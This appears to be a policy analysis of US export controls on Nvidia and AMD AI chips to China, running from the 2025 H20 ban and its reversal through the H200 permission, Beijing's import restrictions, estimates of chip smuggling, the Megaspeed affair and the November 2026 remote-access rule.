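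The claim about Huawei's revenue was weak in 2025. Factory capacity and memory supply, not demand, limited Huawei's output, so extra H20s would mostly have added to China's compute rather than replaced Huawei chips. Lutnick himself told lawmakers in June that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than it needed. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, later criticised the Biden rules for assuming that China could not make enough chips to export. The two officials defended the same policy with conflicting views of Chinese production.

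Washington would also gain less from a future cut-off than the word "addicted" suggests. Chips keep working for years after delivery, so stopping sales would slow the growth of China's compute without taking away what it already had. The April ban had also just shown Chinese companies that they could suddenly lose an American supplier, which gave them a reason to look for another one. According to Phenomenal World, Lutnick's explanation of the plan on television so angered Chinese officials that they told developers not to buy the H20.

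A chip sold to China has to be better than Huawei's, or nobody will depend on it, but a chip that good also helps Chinese AI. Lutnick's rule of staying one step ahead accepts this trade-off, and it could work if the step were small. By the estimates above, though, the H20 was about twice as fast as Huawei's best chip at running models. Trump called the H20 obsolete, which is truer of its processor than its memory, but a truly obsolete chip would not have kept many developers loyal.

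The software argument is the most persuasive part of the case for keeping China dependent on American chips, because developers' habits and tools take years to change. It would be stronger if China could make as many chips as it wanted and American sales took customers from Huawei.

### The six tests

By the tests of motive, the April ban looks more like an attempt to deny China useful chips than a symbolic gesture. The government named a specific danger and targeted memory and link speeds, the H20's real strengths. It also covered equivalent chips, which kept Nvidia from responding with a near copy, as Nvidia had done with the A800. The government told the company privately, and the public learned of the ban from a securities filing six days later, which would be an unlikely approach if the aim were to impress voters.

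The ban's timing fits either a security motive or a bargaining one. DeepSeek's success and the $16 billion order gave officials security reasons to act, and the Institute for Progress had seen reports that regulations covering the H20 might already be ready. But April was also the height of a tariff dispute with China, when a government might want something to trade. The ban was easy to enforce because the affected chips came from two large American companies. Nvidia (2025) reported no H20 sales to Chinese customers in the following quarter. The ban cost billions of dollars, which Nvidia's shareholders bore rather than the officials.

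If the reversal was still meant to deny China compute, it does badly on the same tests. None of the reasons Lutnick and Trump gave in July and August addressed the supercomputer risk that had justified the ban. The 15 percent payment did not address it either, because it did not make the chip less useful in a Chinese supercomputer. The H20 had not changed in the three months between the ban and its reversal, though officials might have reconsidered and decided that it was harmless.

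The test of how officials respond to failure doesn't fit this case well, because they lifted the ban before anyone could know whether it was working. Officials who wanted to deny China the chip would have waited for better evidence, but a good offer was enough reason to lift the ban if they wanted magnets.

A Trump administration official defended the outcome to The Wire China, saying the "optics" were worse than the reality because the H20 now needed a licence, which it had not under Biden. That is true, and the requirement gave Washington a power over each sale that it had lacked, though Biden officials say they would have banned the chip eventually. The reversal is also evidence that the policy was not a display for a domestic audience, because the administration was willing to take criticism from its own side. Security experts, including former officials from Trump's first term, wrote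 to Lutnick calling the decision "a strategic misstep".

### What three months could have changed

The ban lasted about three months, from the first notice until Nvidia's July announcement. Nvidia's two estimates of the sales it lost during the ban add up to $10.5 billion. At about $12,000 per chip, the price the Institute for Progress uses, that is 875,000 chips. Chinese companies had about a million H20s from 2024 and had bought nearly 400,000 more in the weeks before the ban, calculated at the same price. So the ban prevented their stock from growing by roughly another 60 percent.

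The missing H20s had less processing power for training than 150,000 H200s, but for running models they might have matched or beaten 875,000 H100s on some tasks. The ban therefore probably affected how many users Chinese companies could serve, and how much reinforcement learning they could do, more than whether they could train a large model. DeepSeek had trained its V3 model in under two months on about 2,000 chips, so a company that already had its hardware could have started and finished such a run during the ban.

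The American restriction delayed some sales by most of a year rather than preventing them. AMD CEO Lisa Su said that the MI308s the company sold at the end of 2025 filled orders from "very early in 2025" (Gairola, 2026, *AMD CEO Lisa Su says company is not forecasting any China AI*). Nvidia's customers mostly never got their chips, but from August on, Beijing's discouragement was at least as important as anything Washington did. The ban may have contributed to Beijing's stance, though its influence cannot be separated from that of Lutnick's remark or China's older plans for self-sufficiency.

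Nvidia has said that the H20 controls "didn't slow China" (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn't stop China's AI progress*). The company had billions of dollars at stake, and Chinese models released that summer could have run on chips bought before April. A shortage that began in spring would have taken longer than three months to affect new models, so their quality is weak evidence about whether a lasting ban would have worked.

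## Permission to sell the H200 to China

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The H200 was much better than the H20, and US rules had barred its sale there. For most of the following year, the Chinese government allowed hardly any H200s into the country.

### How the two chips compare

The H200's processing score is above 14,000, more than six times the H20's. A Chinese company would therefore need at least six H20s to do as much arithmetic as one H200, and more to make up for the time lost exchanging data between chips.

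The H20 also has less memory than the H200, but that gap is much smaller, according to ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank that opposed the H20 ban. The H200 is therefore good for both training and running models, while the H20 was good only for running them. By August 2026, Nvidia had its Vera Rubin platform, two generations newer than the H200, in full production. But in November, Chinese chips could not match the H200's capabilities, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

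### The announcement and the rule

Trump wrote on social media that he had told President Xi Jinping of the decision, that Xi had "responded positively", and that the United States would receive 25 percent, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump OKs sale of Nvidia AI chips to China and threatens Mexico* (2025). He promised benefits for workers, manufacturers and taxpayers. In TrumpDailyPosts' copy of the message, *Donald J. Trump Truth Social Post 04:29 PM EST 12/08/25* (2025), he also attacked the Biden administration for making companies build "degraded" products that nobody wanted. The H20 was one such product, but Chinese companies had ordered it in bulk, and Trump had agreed that summer to let Nvidia sell it.

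The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule five weeks later. An exporter must meet several conditions to have an application reviewed case by case.

| Condition | What the exporter has to show |
|---|---|
| Technical ceiling | The chip scores under 21,000 and exchanges less than 6,500 gigabytes a second with its memory |
| Volume | China receives no more than half the computing power that US customers have received in the same chip since its launch |
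| American supply | The sale delays no US order for advanced chips and diverts no factory capacity from US customers |
| Customer checks | The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use; the buyer screens its own customers and discloses remote users from China and seven other places |
| Testing | An independent American laboratory confirms the specifications in the United States before export |

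The limits also allow AMD's MI325X. A chip must be under both the processing power limit and the memory speed limit. Some summaries of the rule use "or" instead of "and", which would allow a chip with any amount of processing power if its memory was slow enough. The rule's actual wording doesn't leave a loophole like the one Nvidia used for the A800.

The volume limit depends on past American purchases of each model. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s and that 85 percent went to American customers. China's limit would then be

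2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000 chips.

American buyers have mostly switched to newer chips, so the limit should barely grow. But the combined limit for the H200 and AMD's chip is equivalent to about 890,000 H200s, more than twice what CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce in 2026.

Trump created the revenue share separately from the rule. The day after BIS released the rule, he imposed a 25 percent tariff on imports of the H200 and MI325X. An H200 going from Taiwan to China would normally have no reason to enter the United States, but the testing requirement brings it there, and the government collects the tariff when it enters. CNAS suggests that this may be a way around the constitutional ban on taxing exports, which had cast doubt on the 15 percent deal over the H20. BIS also limited the more lenient review to exports from the United States and kept the presumption of denial for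 chips shipped to China from abroad.

The laboratory test does more to raise revenue than to improve security. A laboratory can confirm that a chip is no more powerful than the exporter says, but it can't find out who will use the chip.

### Too strict to allow sales or too loose to matter

Chris McGuire, one of the analysts behind the Biden administration's controls, made the best-known criticism of the rule after moving to the Council on Foreign Relations. In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, he calls the rule "strategically incoherent". He argues that applying it faithfully would probably block most or all sales, while applying it loosely would address none of the dangers that led to the controls.

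One argument that the rule would block sales is based on limited supply. An exporter has to certify that selling to China will not delay American orders for any of its advanced chips, including newer models. But high-bandwidth memory was scarce, and SK Hynix, the largest memory supplier, had sold its entire output for 2026. CNAS adds that the H200 uses the same TSMC process and packaging as Nvidia's better Blackwell chips. If every part in a Chinese order could have gone into an American one, an exporter cannot honestly certify that the Chinese order will cause no delay.

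The customers are a further obstacle. The most likely buyers were companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, which McGuire says have documented ties to China's military and security services. The Pentagon lists Tencent as a Chinese military company. An exporter would have to certify that such firms will not let the military use their chips, even though Chinese law requires them to help it.

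McGuire expects the requirements to be applied loosely because the government could rarely prove that a certification was knowingly false. Tang and Tran also think the requirements are hard to audit once the chips are abroad. CNAS gives the example of Huawei, which probably used another company, Sophgo, as a front to obtain nearly three million chips from TSMC. CNAS wants BIS to require chips to report their location. This might reveal a diverted shipment, but it could not stop a military user from renting time on a chip that had never moved.

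Parts of this argument are too strong. Selling H200s that Nvidia had already made would divert no factory capacity, so an exporter could truthfully promise as much for existing stock. BIS also applies its own definition of a military end user, so being on the Pentagon's list does not automatically disqualify Tencent. The ceiling and the volume limit are fairly easy to check against specifications and sales records. McGuire's argument is stronger on future supply and the eventual users, and the conditions covering these affect the risks most directly.

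BIS's later conduct suggests that it applied the conditions loosely. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people, that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pressed staff to speed up the approvals. He may only have been clearing a backlog at an agency that had lost many of its licensing staff, but the conditions require judgements about Chinese customers that are hard to make quickly.

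### The administration's defence

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule, Kessler said that export controls should evolve with technology and that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Officials had made the same dependence argument for the H20, a less capable chip. In the rule, BIS said the conditions would keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's and protect the factory capacity that American customers need.

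That standard is much easier to meet than Jake Sullivan's 2022 goal of as large a lead as possible, because China could gain a great deal of compute and still have less than the United States. CNAS opposes the sales but concedes that the American lead will widen even with them if American compute keeps tripling every year while exports to China stay fixed.

The fixed limit is therefore important to the defence, but it may not last. McGuire calculates that the same formula applied to Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, could allow sales of 2.5 million a year later. Those sales would increase the compute China installs in 2027 by more than 1,000 percent, compared with relying on Chinese chips alone. The administration has not adopted such a formula for Blackwell, but it can change the rule at any time.

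CEPA interprets the policy more sympathetically, arguing that the controls have become conditional because the two economies cannot be completely separated. But a government can accept some continued trade and still refuse to sell one of the most useful chips for AI. To justify selling the H200, the administration needs the stronger claim that China will become more dependent on American technology, which requires China to buy the chips.

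### Beijing's response

China had already shown that it might not buy the H200. Beijing had discouraged companies from buying the H20, and the large orders never came. Nvidia blamed geopolitics and growing Chinese competition, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's November 2025 earnings call. On the day of Trump's announcement, LexisNexis' *U.S. to allow Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China, Trump says* (2025) noted that Beijing had told companies not to use American technology, which left it unclear whether any sales would follow.

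Beijing did not publish a ban on the H200. According to CNAS, customs officials reportedly told their agents that the chip could not enter the country, while other officials told technology companies to buy it only if necessary and discussed exemptions for research and universities. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports that by the day BIS released its rule, David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, had said that China was "rejecting" the H200 and outfoxing American strategy. By mid-May, ten Chinese companies had American approval to buy the chip, but Nvidia had not sold them any.

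Beijing relaxed its position slightly in July, when Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all. For running models, Beijing wanted them to use Chinese processors first. This division is practical because Huawei can build chips for running models without the most advanced memory, whereas Chinese substitutes for the H200 in training are weaker.

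### What Nvidia has sold

Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on November 17 that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter to October 25. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she also said the shipments had stopped and that Nvidia had no current plans for more. In August, NVIDIA (2026) had told investors to assume no such revenue from China for the October quarter, so the sales exceeded its forecast, but they made up only about 2 percent of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the period.

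Nvidia did not say how many chips it sold, but prices on China's unofficial market allow a rough estimate. In October 2026 a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. The earlier price was a little under $40,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. At $40,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 60,000 chips. Nvidia probably charged less, so the real number may be higher, though some of the chips may have been other Hopper models. Even 100,000 chips would be about an eighth of the American limit. Reuters reported that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, which is consistent with sales on this scale.

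Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval of large-scale imports. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's figures. Even at $12,000 each, the price of the much weaker H20, the stockpile would be worth $7.2 billion, three times the company's reported sales for the quarter. Most of the chips may still have belonged to Nvidia, intermediaries may have bought them through other countries, or Reuters' two sources may have overestimated the number.

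Kress did not explain why the shipments stopped. Beijing's restrictions are an obvious possible cause, but Nvidia also had reasons in the US to be careful, since Jensen Huang had resigned the week before amid questions about his Chinese contacts. Harvey Jones, the company's new chair, said only that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). By early December Nvidia had not announced any further H200 sales.

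Chinese companies still want American chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. Most of the $16 billion in H20 orders never became sales, and some of these may not either. But they suggest that Beijing, more than the companies, resisted the H200.

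### How a buyer's government can cancel a permission

A ban works without the target's consent, apart from smuggling. A permission needs the agreement of both governments and a willing customer. As a simple approximation,

chips delivered = the smallest of W, B and D

where W is the number Washington permits, B the number Beijing admits and D the number Chinese companies want. By the estimates above, W was about 850,000 and B under 200,000. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered 2 million H200s, according to McGuire, which gives a figure for D.

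With those numbers, B is the smallest. Washington's decision to raise its limit from zero made some sales possible, but only up to the number Beijing would accept. Reducing the American limit from 850,000 to 300,000 would have changed nothing. Actual deliveries differed somewhat, because licences take time and small quantities reached China through intermediaries, but Beijing's limit was the one that constrained sales for most of 2026.

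The unofficial price of an H200 server in China tripled during a year in which Washington was approving sales. American controls had helped create the chip shortage by limiting earlier purchases and continuing to bar newer chips. But some of the price increase came from Beijing's restrictions and rising demand for AI, so attributing all of it to Washington would exaggerate the effect of the American controls.

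The permission also let Beijing admit H200s for training when Chinese companies needed them and keep them out of the rest of the market to protect Huawei's sales. Beijing could therefore control how far China came to depend on US chips, which Washington had meant the sales to encourage.

### The six tests

When officials loosen export controls, the tests have to cover whether they acted as though they wanted chips to reach China and whether they meant the safeguards to work, and these two questions have different answers.

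Officials did seem to want the sales. Trump's stated purposes were broad, but taking a quarter of the revenue is a specific aim, and the tariff and the testing route fit it closely. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that many chips fall below the rule's limits but only the H200 and MI325X meet the tariff's criteria. If the tariff applied to the full $2.4 billion, it would have raised about $600 million, far more than the H20 arrangement could have.

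The timing suggests that diplomacy and lobbying led to the permission. Trump announced it after a summit with Xi, and Huang had spent months asking for the change. Nothing in the record suggests that a new technical finding had made the H200 safe to sell. Like the tariff, the response when Beijing kept the chips out suggests that officials wanted more than a gesture. Kessler pushed his staff to approve the applications faster, when he could have left them pending.

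IAPS describes the safeguards as tough guidelines with weak enforcement. BIS promised to check exporters' certifications routinely, but its staff were reportedly under pressure to issue licences, and few American officials can inspect a Chinese data centre. McGuire says that the conditions on American supply borrow heavily from the GAIN AI Act, a bill in Congress to put American chip buyers first, so Congress was a likely audience for them. Kessler's officials may have believed in the conditions and lacked the means to enforce them, but the promises about supply and military users were at least partly for display. The volume limit was more than display, because a company could exceed it and BIS could check whether it had.

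Willingness to make sacrifices is the least useful test here. The administration accepted criticism from security experts, but the government stood to earn money from each sale, and any harm to American security would come later and affect everyone.

### What each government told the other

Trump presented the H200 as a favour to Beijing by telling Xi first and then publicising his reaction, but at home he presented it as a gain for workers and taxpayers. These messages weaken each other. A concession is a more convincing sign of goodwill when the country making it gives something up, and a 25 percent charge makes this one look like an ordinary sale. China had also just seen Washington ban the H20 without warning, so it had reason to wonder how long the permission would last.

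Beijing's restrictions were a heavier burden, at least for Chinese companies, which had to do without chips they wanted or pay three times as much for them. That makes Beijing's commitment to self-sufficiency more believable. Like Washington's controls, though, the restrictions mostly burdened companies rather than the officials who chose them.

Beijing also sent its message quietly, through customs orders and private guidance. If it had mainly wanted to defy Washington in public, it would have announced a ban. The main audience was probably China's own technology companies, because Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers needed their business. CNAS thinks the ambiguity also preserved China's bargaining position before a Trump-Xi summit planned for April 2026. Washington could hardly demand major concessions for a chip that Beijing appeared not to want, and Beijing might hope to get a better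 chip by holding out. But by letting in some H200s for training over the following months, Beijing also revealed which American chips it still needed.

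## Overseas data centres, smuggling and the November 2026 rule

Chinese companies always had ways to get American chips other than licensed sales. They rented restricted chips in foreign data centres, which was generally legal until November 2026, and illegally bought chips smuggled into China. The Biden administration tried to address both practices in its last days.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere, with exceptions that depended largely on the buyer's country. It also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

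Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investor newsletter critical of the rule, describes the rule's three tiers of countries. A small group of close allies could buy chips freely, while China and other embargoed countries remained barred. The remaining countries, more than 120, faced national limits on compute. The rule also limited how much of their own computing power American cloud companies could place outside the top tier.

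Limiting chip exports to a country such as Malaysia can restrict China's access without anyone having to trace individual chips. If Malaysia can import only about as many chips as its own companies need, few are left over to smuggle or rent out. But honest buyers lose chips too. The rule made allowances for small buyers. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, each could receive chips with a combined processing score of up to 26.9 million a year. That was enough for roughly 1,700 H200s, which score about 15,800 each.

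Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* gives January 13, 2025 as the effective date of the Biden administration's rule, a week before the change of president. Companies generally did not have to comply until May 15, so only the next administration could enforce it.

In May 2025, under the new administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster says the decision came amid protests from industry and from American allies and partners. BIS didn't formally repeal the rule until November 19, 2026, so for 18 months companies had to work out which parts of the published regulations still applied.

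The rollback made it unclear whether exporters still needed a licence to sell advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, a requirement that dated from 2023 and had seemed settled. BIS issued guidance on May 31, 2026 confirming that the requirement remained in force, according to CM Trade Law (2026). Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) raises the possibility that Chinese firms had been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences during an 18-month gap. Trump officials dispute that the gap ever existed, and even if it opened on the day BIS published the Diffusion Rule, it lasted less than 17 months. Although the Diffusion Rule was never enforced, it may have weakened the subsidiary licence requirement, which officials wanted to keep.

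### What an unenforced rule can signal

The Diffusion Rule did convey a message during its first four months. Companies and allied governments probably wouldn't have protested so much if they had expected everyone to ignore it. The protests are evidence that they thought the rule might take effect, but not that they saw it as proof of American resolve.

The rule was weak as a costly signal. Most of the cost of an export control comes from lost sales while it is in force, and the Biden administration left office before any of those losses began. The rule also did not tie the next president's hands in Fearon's sense, because voters rarely punish a president for dropping a predecessor's policy. Trump could even present the reversal as a favour to American business.

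Officials were probably not trying to impress voters either, since the election was over. They may have wanted credit for being tough, but a much simpler document could have earned it. The exceptions for small buyers and approved data centres suggest they expected someone to use the system. They may have hoped the new administration would find it easier to keep a finished rule than to complete an unfinished one.

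The May 2025 decision was a more credible message than the rule itself because buyers could act on it. A company planning a data centre in Malaysia for Chinese customers learned that the national limits would not apply and that no replacement was ready. The administration had chosen to leave renting chips legal for the time being.

### Estimates of smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling often begins when a little-known company outside China orders far more AI chips than its business seems to need. The seller accepts the order, and some of the chips move on to China. Grunewald (2026) finds this pattern in most of the alleged cases he describes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* Renting chips overseas requires no such deception, since the chips can stay in the country that imported them.

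Nobody declares smuggled chips, so analysts look for mismatches in trade figures. Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country where the server was made. If a server goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, finds that the value of servers China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan records exporting to China.

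The gap alone does not prove smuggling. The trade category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China, and Chinese customs would presumably count a licensed H200 server as Taiwanese too. Nanos and colleagues therefore also look at prices. In the Indonesian and Malaysian trade, servers average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary ones, and the average rose sharply in 2026. They estimate that the trade visible in public statistics is worth at least $11 billion for 2026. At $400,000 each, that would be about 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips if each server held eight.

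SemiAnalysis's best-known estimate is much larger. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) say more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. The figure comes from a model that tracks where AI chips are made and where they go. SemiAnalysis sells access to the model, so few outsiders can check it, and public trade figures support only part of the total.

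Converting gigawatts into a number of chips adds more uncertainty. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* bases its total on about 1,000 watts per chip. An H100 needs closer to 1,400 watts including its share of the server and cooling, which would reduce the total to about 1.1 million. At 2,000 watts per chip, a reasonable figure for newer systems, the total would be 750,000.

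Electricity needs can also help to check whether a single buyer is plausibly running the chips it received. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. Grunewald reports that a Bangkok firm in that case received servers worth at least about $2.5 billion. At $34,000 per chip, those servers would hold about 74,000 chips and need about 100 megawatts. Thailand's data centres have only a few hundred megawatts in total. Either one obscure company was using a large part of the country's capacity, or many of the servers were somewhere else.

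| Estimate | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 750,000 to 1.5 million chips | Restricted Nvidia chips that reached China | SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts, converted at 2,000 to 1,000 watts per chip |
| About 220,000 chips | Suspicious server trade in 2026 | Trade figures from Nanos and colleagues, converted at eight chips per server |
| About 240,000 chips | Shipments that one executive allegedly helped arrange | Two people who know her |
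| Almost half of China's AI compute | Smuggled and rented chips together | Grunewald's estimate |

These estimates overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. Only Grunewald's includes rented chips, which may never enter China. But even the smaller figures are large compared with the legal trade. Shortly before Nvidia reported its licensed sales, Grunewald estimated that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China since Washington allowed them in December 2025.

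The difference between smuggling and renting matters for policy because Washington can put pressure on the owner of a rented chip, a company in Malaysia or Thailand that wants to keep buying from Nvidia. A smuggled chip is out of American reach and will work for years. Some officials could therefore reasonably have preferred renting, which kept Chinese companies dependent on American hardware without giving it to them.

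### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed, a company registered in Singapore, may have supplied Chinese customers in both ways. According to Grunewald, it reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It installed servers in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Alibaba reportedly lent it money, with Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral. When New York Times reporters visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees.

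In late 2025 the US government asked Nvidia to audit its customer Megaspeed. Nvidia found about 86,000 chips but not the other 50,000. It told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "counted every one".

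The case became a political scandal in November 2026, when Jensen Huang admitted to a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him. US officials suspect her of spying for China. Nvidia's board opened an investigation on November 8, and Jensen Huang resigned four days later. The board had reinstated him by early December. Some claims about the case are much better supported than others.

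| Claim | Basis | Reply or qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed rented restricted chips to Chinese companies | Press reports | Generally legal at the time |
| Nvidia's audit could not find about 50,000 chips | Press reports on the audit | Nvidia says it later identified nearly all of them |
| Megaspeed smuggled chips into China | Suspicions of US officials and unnamed sources | Megaspeed categorically denies it |
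| Alice Huang helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips, worth $7.5 billion | Two people who know her, speaking to The Information | May overlap with Megaspeed's purchases |
| Alice Huang was a Chinese spy | Suspicions of US officials | Jensen Huang says he did not believe so |

The $7.5 billion exceeds the reported value of everything Megaspeed imported. The Information's Asia bureau chief discusses this gap in the podcast *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026). The gap suggests that there were other intermediaries. If so, proving or disproving the case against Megaspeed would settle only part of the question.

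Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he says he believes Nvidia sold no restricted chips to customers it thought were sending them on to China or would do so. He also says he did not believe Megaspeed was doing this and that he never gave Alice Huang confidential information.

The statement is about what Nvidia believed, not where the chips went, which matters legally because many export rules depend on what the seller knew. Huang did not repeat the claim that Nvidia had counted every chip, and he promised to keep investigating. In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted to China. In December he told the senators that smuggling was too complex for any company to stop alone.

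### BIS and the problem of checking

The audit shows a weakness in enforcement, whatever happened to the missing chips. The US government asked Nvidia, which had sold the chips, to find out whether a large customer was breaking American rules. Nvidia knew its products and could get into the warehouses, but it had billions of dollars in sales to defend. An independent inspection would have been more credible, especially after two operators contradicted the audit.

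BIS had few people to spare after losing many of its licensing staff. Separate agents investigate smuggling, but they depend on licensing staff who can recognise an implausible order. A chip buyer in Southeast Asia can also move servers between warehouses much faster than an American agency can arrange a visit.

Lack of staff may not be the whole explanation. After authorities in Singapore detained Alice Huang, Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the Commerce officials investigating Megaspeed to ask about the case, and the Justice Department then took over the investigation. The order of events doesn't prove that the lawyer's inquiry caused the transfer. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records of how officials handled the case. ABC News reported that Trump suggested Lutnick may have held back restrictions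 on Megaspeed to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, which would point to a choice rather than a shortage of inspectors.

Nvidia has since created a board committee on export controls and the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence. It has also deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. These changes could help, but they leave much of the checking to the seller.

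### What the November rule requires

BIS released its new rule on Sunday, November 15, 2026, filed it for public inspection the next day and put it into effect on November 19. Until then, BIS had interpreted the export rules as not covering remote access. It advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

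The new rule gets around that interpretation without fully abandoning it. It controls chips according to what the data centre will do with them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence if the exporter knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, describes the rule less precisely as treating remote access as an export.

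The threshold is a combined processing score of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. DeepSeek trained V3 in two months on about 2,000 similar chips. With 760, the same run would have taken about five months, if nothing else changed. A leading model now needs far more compute than V3 did in 2024, so the limit should make it hard to train one in a single rented data centre.

BIS anticipated that companies might divide the work between several sites, so the threshold applies to "linked" data centres as a group if their operators have networked them to share resources and work as a unit. But a company that only wants to run a finished model for its customers has less need to link its sites. It could rent 700 H200s in each of several separate data centres, and users would not notice which one handled their requests. The threshold therefore restricts training more than the use of finished models.

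The control also covers chips that have already left the United States. If a data centre in Thailand switches from local customers to Chinese ones and passes the threshold, whoever makes the change needs a licence. Centres already serving Chinese companies at that scale have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence to continue. Without one, they "face future export restrictions", which sounds more like a threat to block their next chip order than an immediate ban. Morrison Foerster thinks BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements could be challenged.

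The rule also addresses smuggling. Advanced chips now need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. Chips going to companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list, and BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with penalties, including import restrictions.

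Gayed sees the exemption as a commercial advantage for American cloud companies over foreign ones in five growing markets. It does give them that advantage, but it also has a security rationale, because American authorities can more easily question and punish an American company. Officials may well have had both aims. The resulting rule is much narrower than the Diffusion Rule's worldwide limits, though it restores some of the control over third countries that the administration gave up in 2025.

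There is also an exemption for "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. BIS says these do not pose the same security threat. But the same chips can be switched from recommending videos to training a language model, so the data centre's owner would need to know what its customer was running. Many customers would prefer to keep that private.

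The rule has at least one large gap. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad. The new control applies to exports and to transfers in foreign countries, so it seems not to cover these data centres. By November, the House had passed a bill on remote access that might go further.

Under earlier rules, a chip factory must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip unless it has specific grounds to think otherwise. The last main part of the new rule removes some of those grounds for designers based in places that need a licence for AI chips. The change is a response to the danger that Chinese companies will use a front to have chips made abroad, as Huawei probably did with Sophgo.

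### Why the rule came in November

The rule looks like damage control on timing alone. It came three days after Jensen Huang resigned and days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Reuters described the Commerce Department as "scrambling to show" a crackdown. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, published on the day of the resignation, says the rule could help the department push back against its critics.

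But work on the problem had started well before the scandal. On August 7, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips abroad. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had prompted the review by drawing attention to the loophole. BIS had also promised in May 2025 to replace the Diffusion Rule. The scandal probably explains the rule's release on a Sunday in November better than it explains the decision to have a rule.

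Haste may also have affected the rule's contents. Morrison Foerster says the industry generally expected some of the changes but not others. If officials added provisions or cut short their review to publish quickly, that could explain the unclear wording on existing data centres. BIS is taking public comments for 60 days after publication, so companies can object to the threshold and the rules on linked sites, although both are already in force.

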